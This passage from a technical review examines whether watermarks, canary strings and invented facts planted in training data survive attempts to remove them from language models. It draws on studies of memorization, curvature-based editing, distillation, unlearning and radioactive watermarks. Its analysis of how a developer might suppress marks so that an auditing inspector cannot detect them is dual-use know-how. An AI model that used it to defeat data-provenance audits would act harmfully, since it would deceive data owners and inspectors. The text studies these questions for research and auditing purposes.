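They also set a tiny share of each model's parameters to zero, the ones that had contributed most to memorization. The models stopped reciting the sampled sequences. The loss on other text rose by less than 0.1 in the smaller interventions, although a rise of 0.1 already means about 10% higher perplexity. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head (a component that passes information between words) was enough to stop the recitation. These results suggest that memorization of a string depends on a small part of the model. The researchers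 caution that the effects on other predictions remain unclear, and they tested only whether the models still recited the sequences.

### Shared and private directions in the weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, is perhaps the most direct attempt to separate memorized text from other abilities. It examines how sharply the loss curves as the model's weights change.

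*Curvature* is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. Near the end of training the slope is close to zero in most directions, so curvature largely determines how much damage a weight change does:

change in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (distance moved)²

If the weights move by 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100, the loss rises by 0.5. The same move in a direction with curvature 0.1 raises it by 0.0005. A direction with low curvature is called *flat*.

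Earlier research found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved. The model reproduces the exact text only while certain weights keep precise values, and a small change to them prevents this. Merullo and colleagues looked for memorization in the flattest directions, which may seem odd given this finding.

They did so because they averaged the curvature over many examples. As an invented illustration, suppose that one of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 100 in a direction that doesn't affect the other 999. The average curvature in that direction is 0.1. Now suppose that all 1,000 examples use another direction, perhaps for grammar, and each has a curvature of 1 in it. The average there is 1, ten times higher. Averaging therefore makes a direction that matters a great deal to one example look flatter than a direction that matters moderately to all of them.

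Nobody can calculate the full curvature of a large model, since it involves every pair of weights, so Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation. They split some of the model's weight matrices into components, ordered these from most to least curved, and removed the flattest ones. The method estimates curvature from ordinary text and needs no list of passages to forget, but they used known memorized passages to decide which parts of the model to edit.

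The two kinds of component differ only in degree. In one layer of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the flatter half responded about 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded about 26% more strongly to other text. Even so, removing flat components strongly affected recitation. The table compares this edit with BalancedSubnet, which cuts out weights important for chosen passages, and with a simpler edit that removes a matrix's smallest components regardless of curvature.

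| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Famous quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Edit that ignores curvature | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

No method had targeted the quotations. BalancedSubnet learned to suppress text like its examples and left most of the quotations in place, whereas the curvature edit removed most of both the examples and the quotations. This difference matters for watermarks because an archive keeps its canary secret, so a developer can't list it for removal. An edit that weakens memorized text in general might still affect it.

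The simpler edit did about as well in this model, so curvature itself may not make the difference. In a version with a billion parameters, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the quotations. The model recited 27.7% of them after the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% after the simpler one.

An experiment with an image classifier is closer to the case of a random mark. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a model can learn only by memorizing them individually. The edit cut the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the model then gave the true label for 66.5% of those images. Removing these arbitrary memories did not hurt accuracy on new images, which rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, as the redundancy argument predicts. In the language model, where the edit also affected natural text, average loss on other text rose by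 about 0.18.

### Rare facts near the memorized end

The same edit affected the language model's abilities very unevenly:

| Kind of task | Performance kept after the curvature edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% |

The edited model's losses in math were mostly in arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, it set out exactly the same steps as before the edit, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

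The third row is the relevant one for a developer who wants to keep the knowledge in a marked collection, because it tests whether the model can answer without being given the documents. If a model answered 80% of such questions correctly before the edit, keeping 74–86% of that performance would leave it at 59–69%.

Even that range may be optimistic for specialized material. Merullo and colleagues sorted facts by roughly how common they were, based on another model's training data. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, rose or fell by a few points. Accuracy on the rarest, such as a company and its chief executive, fell by 78%. A controlled archive's contents are likely to be more obscure than the names of chief executives. On this evidence, a developer who removed flat components wholesale to try to catch an unknown canary would probably lose much of what the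 model had learned only from the archive.

Removing one known string need not do the same harm. Two flat directions can be perpendicular to each other, and the formula for the harm depends only on the angle between them. Merullo and colleagues removed many flat directions together, so rare facts were lost along with the recitations, whether or not they were related. A method aimed at a single canary could leave the rest intact, provided the model had not stored the canary and the facts around it as one continuous text.

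*CurvDelta* (2026) instead keeps the directions that matter to retained material fixed and changes the model only in flat directions, where changes have little effect on that material. On TOFU and MUSE, two standard unlearning benchmarks, it improved the balance between forgetting and retention, and its retention came close to that of a retrained model. Its ability to protect an archive's contents presumably depends on the text used to estimate the curvature. If that text omits a rare fact, the direction the fact depends on looks flat, and the method can change the model in that direction.

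Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect that some memorized text would return after further training. Their tests measure exact or near-exact recitation, so we don't know how the edited model's loss on the memorized passages compares with its loss on similar text it had never seen.

### Natural passages and random strings

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) argued that memorized text can't be cleanly separated from general ability. Huang, Yang and Potts took partly trained Pythia models and continued training two copies of each, one on the original data and one on the same data with new passages inserted at regular intervals. The first copy shows what the second would have been like without the passages, which is the comparison needed to test watermark removal.

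The copy that had never seen the passages predicted about a quarter of their memorized tokens correctly because it could already model English. Huang and colleagues then transplanted internal activations into it from the copy that had memorized the passages. Some transplants made the receiving copy produce the next memorized token, and more than half of these still worked when that copy used its own components for the next stage of processing. Such transplants never produced more than a token or two. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model memorizes part of a passage and fills in the rest using its general language ability, so there is no separate store of memorized text to delete.

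Three unlearning methods from earlier work were also tested on a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, using prompts that started at a different place in the passage or replaced a word with a similar one. With two of the methods, these changes raised the share of passages that could be extracted in full from 22% to 56%. The third method was more resistant to extraction but often left the model repeating itself.

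Newer methods do better on this test but don't fully pass it. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the prompts for OLMo-2, the average longest match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens in the model edited with the curvature method, and from 4.6 to 9.8 in the model edited with BalancedSubnet.

Most of this evidence concerns passages that make sense, whereas a model can't use its knowledge of English to fill in a missing piece of a random string. Huang and colleagues also tested shuffled versions of their passages, with the same tokens in random order, and the models generally memorized these less well than the originals. In text without clear structure, the memorized tokens depended more on relatively rare tokens earlier in the sequence, which fits the idea of a narrow route to a canary. However, the models still memorized some shuffled text, and the better models memorized more of it. Huang and colleagues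 suggest that models may learn a general way of storing arbitrary text from web addresses, identifiers and the like. If a canary relies on the same mechanism, crude removal could also affect identifiers the developer wants the model to remember.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, compared the two kinds of text by training small models on simple children's stories. In one version, 100 of the stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, the 100 repeated stories had random sequences of tokens attached, much like the canaries an archive might add to its documents. Another 20,000 stories appeared once. The researchers then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the repeated material.

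One of their two methods was highly effective on the random strings and did little damage to the model, but it was less effective on the repeated stories and did more damage. The other method worked poorly on both. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a developer can remove atypical canaries with minimal harm but that natural text is much harder to remove. Their results support the redundancy argument for random strings, though they present the study mainly as a warning about removal.

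The study is also useful because it measured loss instead of recitation, which is closer to what an inspector would test. It had no control strings, so a large rise in loss on the canaries does not establish that the model's response to them returned to normal. It measured damage by the loss on other stories, which does not show whether the model still remembered the stories the canaries were attached to. The developer would want to know that.

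Ghosal and colleagues use a simplified network to explain the difference mathematically. Training favours solutions with small weights, and a network can memorize a natural sequence with smaller weights if it reuses its existing general-purpose features. Removing the sequence then disturbs those features. A random string presumably allows less reuse, but the theorem is about natural sequences and doesn't establish how canaries behave.

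Another experiment in the paper suggests that other parts of a model can sometimes depend on a memorized string. The experiment forced memorization into separate neurons by letting repeated sequences update only those neurons. Switching them off afterwards still harmed the model's performance on new text, and the harm grew as training went on, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence. Removing a canary that has been in a model through a long pretraining run could cause harm for the same reason.

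The paper's own solution is to build the model from the start with neurons that become active only for a particular repeated sequence. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching these neurons off closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and unseen ones, without making the model worse on other text. Closing half the gap would not satisfy an inspector, because in the running example it would raise the loss on the canary only from 2.0 to 2.5, for a z-score of −2.5. The developer must also identify the repeated sequences before training, so the approach cannot be applied to a finished model.

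### What a student model inherits

*Distillation* trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the student picked up the teacher's skills but not its memorized text, that would be further evidence that the two are separable. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured whether this happens in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, a study done at Meta with models from three families.

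In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the teacher, on a million passages of web text. They trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same passages. One copy, the baseline, learned to predict the actual next tokens. The other, the student, learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. A passage counted as memorized if a model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

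The teacher memorized 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The student inherited 18 (0.9%) of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the baseline had not.

The paper also reports that the student recovered 78% of the teacher's advantage over the baseline in general performance. The published perplexities match that figure for OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, but they imply only about 19% for the Pythia models, where the count of 18 comes from. The Pythia student avoided nearly all of the teacher's extra memorization but also missed most of its extra skill. The OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 students gained far more of that skill and memorized less than the baseline, so they are better evidence that skill can be separated from memorization.

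Borkar and colleagues attribute the result to the difference in training objectives. Ordinary training pushes a model to give the actual next token a high probability even when it has no basis for predicting it, which a small model can then do only by memorizing. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities can remain uncertain. Of the 706 passages the student did memorize, both the teacher and the baseline had also memorized 676, and these were mostly easy to compress. Random strings are very hard to compress, so a canary would seem to be among the last things to pass to a student.

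However, the comparison is imperfect because the web passages contained no duplicates, whereas a canary recurs across many documents. A teacher that had memorized the canary thoroughly would assign each of its tokens a probability near 100%, and a student trained on the same documents would learn to do the same. Distillation on marked text could therefore transfer the mark quite faithfully.

Developers often can't see a teacher's probabilities, so they train the student on text the teacher generated. In Borkar and colleagues' experiment, this produced the same overall rate of memorization as training on the probabilities, but the student inherited about 2.7 times as many of the passages that the teacher had memorized and the baseline had not, 50 in total. They also cite Dankers and Raunak (2025), who found that student models in machine translation typically inherit what their teachers memorized.

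All these counts cover only exact recitation, and Borkar and colleagues cite work in which a student did reveal information about its teacher's training data under more sensitive tests. They also measure skill broadly, using perplexity on unseen web text and two general benchmarks. A student could do well on all of these measures without learning any rare facts from the passages its teacher read.

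## Watermarks spread across the wording of a text

A watermark that biases word choice spreads its signal over thousands of ordinary words, so the developer has no single string to remove. The signal may still reveal that a model was trained on the collection, even if the model never repeats a sentence from it.

### Counting green words

The usual green-list watermark splits words into green and red using a secret key and the last few tokens, so a word that is green after "an old" may be red after "the old". Before the language model picks each token, the software raises the green tokens' scores. The watermark can be added to an archive of human-written documents by having a language model reword them.

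Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, used a version in which a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each position and the higher scores multiply the odds of a green token by about 20. A 25% chance of picking a green token becomes 87%, but a 0.1% chance becomes only 2%. The watermark therefore depends on places where several words would do. When a model rewords a document, it has little freedom to change names, dates and figures, so the bias toward green tokens probably affects the phrasing more than the facts. This is a reason to think the watermark's signal could be separated from the facts.

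An inspector who has the key can count the green words in a text. Suppose the text has T words, G of them green, and chance alone would make a share γ of them green. The expected count is γT, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1−γ)T), so

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

A high positive score points to the watermark here, whereas in the loss tests a negative score did.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and 52% of the words a model produces are green. A sample of 10,000 words then contains 5,200 green words, compared with 5,000 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 50, so z is 4. The developer then trains the model further and cuts the green share to 50.5%. The same test now gives a z of 1, which about one in six unmarked models would reach by chance. But if the inspector collects 160,000 words, 80,800 of them are green, compared with 80,000 expected by chance. The standard deviation is now 200, so z is 4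 again.

| Green words in the output | z at 10,000 words | Words needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4 | 10,000 |
| 51% | 2 | 40,000 |
| 50.5% | 1 | 160,000 |
| 50.1% | 0.2 | 4 million |

The number of words needed to detect the watermark grows with the square of the reduction in the lean, so a developer who cuts the lean to a quarter makes the test require sixteen times as many words. An inspector who can make enough queries can still detect it. A canary, by contrast, has a fixed length, and once its loss is back within the range of the control strings' losses, measuring it again adds no evidence.

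The supply of useful words is limited, though, because repeated phrases aren't independent evidence. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of a token and the tokens before it only once, and they found that their results levelled off beyond a certain amount of text. A company that restricts access to its model could stop an inspector well before that point. Without the key, the developer can't count the green words, and so can't tell how much of the model's lean toward them is left.

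### What a model inherits

*Radioactivity* is the tendency of a model trained on watermarked text to reproduce the watermark's bias. The term comes from earlier work on images, and Sander and colleagues showed that the effect also occurs in language models. They had Llama-2-chat 7B write 100,000 instructions with answers (about 14 million tokens), once with a watermark and once without. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1 7B, on mixtures of the two datasets. The watermark made no significant difference to the fine-tuned model's benchmark scores.

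Because the green list keeps changing, the model learns many slight preferences, each for certain words after a certain pair of words, rather than a single set of green words. Most word pairs carry no such preference, so counting green words in text the model writes freely is a weak test. When the researchers had access to the model's predictions, they fed it watermarked text and recorded its most likely next token at each position. This recreates the contexts in which the preferences formed. Without that access, they prompted the model with watermarked instructions and scored its answers, which took about 1.5 million generated tokens.

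The results also depended on whether the inspector had the model's training texts. Each p-value below is the probability that a model with no exposure to the watermark would score at least as high.

| Inspector can see | Inspector has the training texts | Inspector has only similar watermarked texts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions | Below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of training data marked | Below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
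| Only its answers | Below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | Below 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% marked |

An archive has the texts it marked, so the middle column applies to it. The archive doesn't need to know which of those texts the developer used. In a test on a model whose training data was 5% watermarked, the p-value was still below 10⁻³⁰ when only a tenth of the inspector's texts had been in that data.

The right-hand column matters more for removal. Its test used passages the model had never seen, so the response can't come only from memorization. A developer who stopped the model from reciting anything in the collection would probably leave much of the lean in place.

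These p-values are valid only if the inspector excludes phrases the model may have copied from its prompts. When the prompts contain watermarked text, the copied phrases contain many green words, so an inspector who counts them could accuse an innocent developer with apparent certainty. Sander and colleagues tested a model that had never trained on watermarked data. The average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ when they didn't exclude such phrases and 0.42 when they did, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

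A watermark can also be easy to detect in a text and hard to detect in a model trained on it. When one preceding token determined the green list, testing the trained model gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴. With two tokens it was 10⁻¹⁰, and with four it was about 0.04, although the watermark remained almost as easy to detect in the training texts. Longer sequences recur less often, so the model has less chance to learn to favor the green-list tokens that follow them.

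All of these models were exposed to the watermark while being fine-tuned on a small dataset. In pretraining, an archive's documents might be a tiny fraction of the text, and the watermark became harder to detect in these experiments as the marked share fell. But its signal grew stronger during training as the model fitted the text more closely. In a separate test on fully watermarked data, the p-value was about 10⁻²¹ after one pass through the data and 10⁻³⁵ after four.

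### Further training on unmarked text

Sander and colleagues also tested whether a developer could remove the watermark's signal by fine-tuning the model again, this time on conversations written by people. In the first round, 10% of the training data was watermarked. The second round raised the p-value of the watermark test from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸.

The lean itself changed much less than the p-values. If the inspector scored equal amounts of text both times, these p-values correspond to z-scores of about 7.9 and 5.6, so the lean had shrunk by roughly 30%. It would have to shrink by nearly 80% to bring the z-score below a threshold of 1.7. Scoring twice as much text would restore the original p-value, as long as the extra text still helped.

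This was also the weaker version of the test, because the inspector did not have the training texts. An archive that had its own documents to test with might have found more. The published result covers only the watermark, so we don't know how the second round of training affected what the model had learned in the first.

### A watermark that passes to a student

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, tested whether a watermark passes from a teacher model to a student along with a useful skill. TextSeal, a watermark developed at Meta, has no green list. For each candidate token, the software uses a secret key and the three preceding tokens to generate a number R between 0 and 1. If p is the probability the model gives that token, the software picks the token with the highest value of

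R^(1/p)

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and an R of 0.5, and another has a probability of 0.1 and an R of 0.8. Their values are 0.46 and 0.11, so the first token is chosen despite its lower R. When the probabilities are equal, the token with the higher R is chosen. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is exactly as likely as it would be without the watermark, but someone with the key can still see that the chosen tokens tend to have a high R. TextSeal alternates between two such keys so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer.

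The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter model write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, using TextSeal, one of two other watermarks, or none. The other two were SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini, and Gumbel-max, the older method on which TextSeal is based. They trained the 3-billion-parameter student only on correct solutions to problems it couldn't already solve. They then tested the student on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which it had scored 64.5% before training.

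| Watermark on the solutions | Accuracy, all solutions kept | Accuracy, equal number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 78.8% |
| SynthID | 75.2% | 78.8% |
| Gumbel-max | 78.8% | 77.7% |
| TextSeal | 79.9% | 81.0% |

All the students improved by 10 to 15 percentage points when they trained on all the solutions that were kept. TextSeal's watermark probably doesn't explain its higher scores. The student trained on unmarked solutions did better with 1,991 of them than with 2,400, which suggests that scores can vary by about three points between runs.

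All three watermarks carried over to the student models. TextSeal gave the strongest result, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰, although the researchers had the best conditions for detection because they had the predictions and the exact training texts. The student with no watermark gained much the same mathematical skill as the others, so the skill did not depend on the mark, and a method that removed only the mark would not have to reduce it. But the experiment didn't test removal, and it measured a general skill rather than knowledge of facts found in a single collection.

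In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues reached a contrary result on durability. They reduced inherited watermarks to undetectable levels while the student models kept their benchmark performance. However, a bias in word choice that is undetectable in one test may be detectable in a larger one, as the word counts above show.

### Replacing words with rarer synonyms

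An owner can also mark existing human-written text by changing a few words in each sentence. *LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) replaces up to five of the rarest words in a sentence with rarer synonyms, for example "speedy" for "quick" and "sluggish" for "lazy", but leaves names unchanged. Rare words are hard for a model to predict, so a model that predicts them well in a passage has probably trained on that passage.

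To test a model, the owner compares marked passages that may have been in the training data with similar marked passages that certainly weren't. German and colleagues report the result as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training passage scores higher than a randomly chosen held-back one. Chance gives 50%. They trained models on book excerpts with and without the mark, then trained them further on something else:

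| Model and later training | Marked excerpts, before and after | Unmarked excerpts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, company emails | 96.9% → 90.6% | 79.0% → 72.6% |
| Pythia-410M, company emails | 97.0% → 86.7% | 87.3% → 76.2% |
| Pythia-410M, instruction tuning on quiz questions | 97.0% → 93.7% | 87.3% → 82.1% |

German and colleagues conclude that the mark makes detection more robust to later training. After training on the emails, however, detection fell almost equally with and without the mark, by 6.3 and 6.4 points in the larger model and by 10.3 and 11.1 in the smaller one. The marked excerpts stayed easier to detect mainly because they were easier to detect before this training. The difference was clearer only after instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests. Detection then fell by 3.3 points with the mark and 5.2 without it.

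Small differences between passages add up, as green words do. In another of their tests, on LLaMA-1 7B without any later training, six marked passages from each group were enough to show that a model had trained on the excerpts, compared with about 40 unmarked ones. A developer would therefore have to bring the AUROC close to 50% to avoid detection by an owner with a large collection.

It is less clear how much of this response comes from the mark. The unmarked excerpts also scored well above chance, because the test measures how well the model has memorized the whole passage. A model trained on the original excerpts might respond to the marked versions too, since most of the words are the same. That model is the right comparison for a developer who wants to remove only the mark, but the table doesn't include it. The synonyms also follow a rule instead of being drawn at random, so the owner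 can't compare them with equally likely alternatives, as they could with a canary.

If the response comes largely from memory of the passages, suppressing it would mean weakening the model's memory of their wording in general. That could erase more knowledge than removing a few unusual synonyms would, especially where a fact appears in only one wording.

### A mark in reward scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, went further by leaving a mark in a model without giving it any marked text. Some developers improve a student model by having another company's model grade its answers. The student writes every answer itself and receives only scores. In this study, the grader added up to 5 points out of 100 to adequate answers that followed a secret preference, and took off up to 5 points from those that did the opposite.

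Some of the preferences were superficial, such as closing a solution with "Therefore" instead of "So". Others concerned how to solve a problem, for instance whether to prove a result in geometry with or without coordinates. The researchers measured the mark as the difference between marked and unmarked students in how often their correct answers followed the preference. They then trained both kinds of student further in the same way:

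| Mark and later training | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|
| Closing word, ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6 and 64.9 points on two tests | 39.2 and 58.4 points |
| Closing word, further training with unmarked scores | 43.6 and 64.9 points | 43.4 and 65.5 points |
| Solution strategies, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4 points | 15.2 points |
| Solution strategies, further training with unmarked scores | 15.4 points | 18.7 points |
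| Solution strategies, training to balance the preferences | 15.4 points | 7.2 points |
| Solution strategies, training to reverse the preferences | 15.4 points | 1.8 points |

Ordinary training barely affected the preferred strategies, while training aimed at the mark removed most of it. The inspector's test used a different score, with a threshold of 1.5 for strategies, and the marked students scored between 6.6 and 8.3. If that score fell in proportion to the difference, balancing the preferences would leave it between 3 and 4, which still fails the test, and reversing them would bring it just below 1, which passes.

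The people who reversed the watermark's preferences already knew those preferences, which a developer trying to remove a secret watermark wouldn't. Li and colleagues also don't say in their written conclusions how removal affected the student models' accuracy, so the result is better evidence about suppressing the watermark than about keeping what the models learned.

These preferences for certain strategies are part of how the model solves problems, so later training may preserve them for the same reason that it preserves the skill. A green-list watermark instead creates slight preferences for one word after a certain pair of words, which don help the model solve problems. The persistence of the strategies is therefore weak evidence of how long the watermark's word preferences would last.

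### When the documents are unlearned

*WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses watermarks to measure whether an unlearning method has removed the influence of someone's data from a model. Each owner marks their documents with a different watermark. After a developer unlearns one owner's documents, the strength of that owner's watermark in the model's answers is supposed to show how much influence those documents still have.

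The more usual check is whether the model has become worse at reproducing the documents or answering questions about them. Lu and colleagues point out that this can mislead when other documents contain the same information. If two news agencies report the same event, a model retrained without one agency's articles may still answer correctly from the other's. To study such cases, they built a collection of 8,000 abstracts of academic papers in 20 subject areas, each representing one owner. It includes exact and paraphrased copies, so the documents to forget can overlap with the ones to keep.

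They require the measure to be *calibrated*. If a model has trained on only k of the n documents it was supposed to forget, the average strength of the watermark should follow

average strength ∝ k / n

When the watermark's signal is at half its original strength, half of the documents' influence remains, and when the signal is at zero, none remains. Researchers can check this by retraining models on known fractions of the documents.

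In those retrained models, however, a document's wording and content are either both present or both absent, so the check doesn't cover a model whose developer has removed the watermark but kept the knowledge. Such a model would score zero, as if it had never trained on the documents. A WaterDrum score of zero therefore proves that a model has forgotten the documents only if the watermark can't be removed without the content.

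Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, asked whether unlearning still works when the documents supplied to the unlearning method are incomplete, reworded or watermarked. They used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, and WMDP, a benchmark that tests hazardous knowledge in fields such as biosecurity. They ran two standard unlearning methods with the original documents, copies with 30% of the tokens hidden, copies reworded by a language model, and watermarked rewordings.

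Each version reduced the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions about as much as the original documents did, and preserved general knowledge about equally well. Hiding tokens noticeably weakened the unlearning only when more than 30% were hidden. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the words carrying the core meaning mostly determine what the model forgets, and these words usually remain after rewording.

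This is discouraging for a developer who hopes to remove a watermark by unlearning the marked documents, because the methods removed the knowledge in the documents whether or not the wording carried a watermark. They might remove the knowledge in an archive's documents even more thoroughly if no other source had taught the model the same facts.

The study doesn't show whether unlearning would also remove a watermark. The watermarked text appeared only during unlearning, so the model had not already learned the watermark's word preferences. If unlearning acts mainly on meaning, it could remove the knowledge but leave some of these preferences, because a preference for one word after a common pair of words can show up in text on any subject. The developer would then lose what the model learned from the archive and could still fail a test for the archive's watermark.

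## Marks made of invented facts

An invented fact, unlike a bias in word choice, has a meaning, so a developer who knows about it can try to make the model unlearn it like any other fact. But the model learns it the way it learns real facts, which are usually harder to remove than a memorized string.

### How Heritage Pie is made and tested

Cui and colleagues pick a random category, such as food, clothing or buildings, from FrameNet, a database that groups English words by the situations they describe. A language model names a fictional item in that category and lists 50 real possibilities for each of its attributes. The researchers then draw one possibility per attribute at random. For one fictional item, Heritage Pie, they drew Argentina as the country, pheasant as the protein, okra as the vegetable and papaya as the fruit. Another language model then writes varied documents about the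 item. One document about Heritage Pie describes a traditional dessert in which papaya nectar balances the slightly slimy okra.

The random draw keeps the test fair, as it does with a canary, even if a model that has never read about the pie assigns a higher probability to France than to Argentina as its origin. Choosing one attribute from each of four lists of 50 gives 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible pies. The controls are pies with other attributes from the same lists, such as a French pie made with turkey.

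In the first experiments, the researchers trained models with 160 million parameters from scratch on 100 million tokens of text. With 256 documents about the pie, which made up less than 0.1% of the training text, the response was significant at every document length tested. Longer documents needed fewer copies, and inventions with more attributes produced a stronger response. It made little difference whether the passages stood alone or were placed inside other documents. The response weakened when the researchers enlarged the rest of the training text to as much as a billion tokens.

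Varied wording also weakened the watermark slightly. Cui and colleagues compared exact repeats of one document, paraphrases of it, separately written documents, and documents in different styles, such as news articles and forum threads. The response was weaker when the wording varied more, though the differences shrank as the number of documents grew. They explain that a model can't rely on memorized phrases when the phrases keep changing. Varied wording may still benefit the owner, because Allen-Zhu and Li's results on biographies suggest that it helps a model connect a fact to a name.

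Variation also helps the documents get past filters that remove duplicates before training. In a test with 25 documents, the longest repeated phrase was "The Heritage Pie is a", which appeared only five times. A stricter filter, built to find phrases with an unusual combination of frequency and predictability, easily picked out random strings and repeated passages but not the Heritage Pie documents. However, these filters checked only the wording, not whether Heritage Pie exists.

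To test a larger model, Cui and colleagues took OLMo-7B, already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and continued its pretraining on 100 million more, along with 1,000 documents about the pie. The z-score was −5.374 after this pretraining and −4.6 after instruction tuning on the TriviaQA quiz questions. If the spread of the control losses stayed the same, the tuning closed about 14% of the gap between the pie and the controls. It would have had to close about 68% to reach the threshold of −1.7.

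This was a fairly easy test. The documents about the pie came at the very end of pretraining and made up at least 0.5% of that last stage, several times the share that was enough in the small models. Quiz questions also give a model practice in recalling facts, whereas the school mathematics in Chen and colleagues' experiments made models forget most of the facts they had learned.

The researchers also asked the tuned model about each attribute 100 times, as an inspector without access to its probabilities might. On average, 76.5% of the answers contained the planted attribute. They compared this result with the scores the same answers would have received if random combinations of attributes had been correct, which gave a z-score of 15.78.

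That score isn't comparable with the loss scores. Suppose the model gives the planted answer a share *a* of the time and never names any other candidate on the lists. A random candidate is the planted one with probability 1/50, so a random combination of four has an average accuracy of 0.02*a* and a standard deviation of about 0.07*a*. Then

z = (a − 0.02a) / 0.07a = 14

and *a* cancels out. A model that gave the planted answers only 10% of the time would score as high as one that gave them 76.5% of the time. The score would fall if the model had a favorite wrong answer. If it said France 90% of the time and had an equally strong favorite for each ingredient, z would be about 1.3. An inspector therefore needs to look at the answers themselves as well as the score.

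The score of 15.78 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. On a bell curve, it would correspond to odds far longer than one in a trillion trillion. But there are only 6.25 million possible pies, so the random draw can't guarantee a false-accusation rate below one in 6.25 million, which is still very low.

Cui and colleagues tested the mark against filtering and ordinary later training, but not against a developer who knows about the pie and tries to make the model unlearn it.

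### A fact that nothing else depends on

An archive has to keep invented facts separate from its real content. If its history of Argentine trade attributed a boom to exports of the invented Heritage Pie, a model trained on it would learn something false about trade. Even an isolated invention does some harm, because the model may repeat it to anyone who asks. Cui and colleagues suggest hiding the passages from ordinary visitors, as a website can do with a canary.

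The pie is fairly harmless because it is isolated. The isolation also means that no true answer depends on it, so a developer who identified it could in principle remove it without losing anything of value.

The invented pie is protected mainly because the developer doesn't know about it. No independent source confirms that it exists, but none confirms the archive's rarest real facts either. A developer who removed every claim found only in the archive would lose much of what made the archive worth training on.

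A true fact that many others depend on would be harder to remove. Suppose dozens of documents in an archive depend on the fact that a merchant owned three ships. If a developer removed that fact from the model, the model might work it out again from the other facts, or lose some of them too.

But a model's knowledge of a true fact proves little about where the model learned it. Other texts may repeat what the archive published, as fan pages do in Zhang and colleagues' Harry Potter example. A true fact, such as how many ships the merchant owned, also can't be chosen at random.

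Invented facts can spread in the same way. Cui and colleagues' paper gives the pie's country and ingredients, so a model that can reproduce them today may have learned them from the paper.

An archive could choose at random which true facts to release and keep the others as controls. The mark would then be part of the knowledge the developer wants, so removing it would remove that knowledge too. Zhang and colleagues consider a similar test, which compares a published text with its unpublished drafts, but reject it because other writers may repeat the published text but not the drafts. This objection is weaker for a collection with few readers, but an inspector would still have to rule out that the model learned the facts from another source.

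### What it costs to remove a fact

Experiments with invented people test whether an isolated fact is really easy to remove. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, created 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers each. A model fine-tuned on these has no other source for the facts, much as with Heritage Pie. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest.

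To check what remains, they compare wrong answers with a reworded version of the right one:

truth ratio = average probability of wrong answers / probability of the right answer

with each probability adjusted for length. This is close to comparing the pie with its controls. A loss of 2.0 on the right answer and 3.0 on each wrong one gives e⁻³/e⁻², or about 0.37, while a model with no preference would score about 1.

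Maini and colleagues were optimistic that developers could remove a person who appears only a few times in the training data without harming the model. But the four methods they tried were weak, and they found it hard to remove some authors without affecting the others. Later that year, *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reported that forgetting 2 authors was fairly straightforward, but that simple methods quickly damaged models when the number rose to 10 or 20.

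In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) report much better results. Their method alternates between restoring what the model should keep and making it less certain about what it should forget. The table compares the method, on a Llama model with a billion parameters, with gradient ascent, which only trains the model to make the unwanted answers less probable. Utility combines the model's scores on the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts.

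| Model | Utility, 2 authors removed | Probability of their answers | Utility, 20 authors removed | Probability of their answers |
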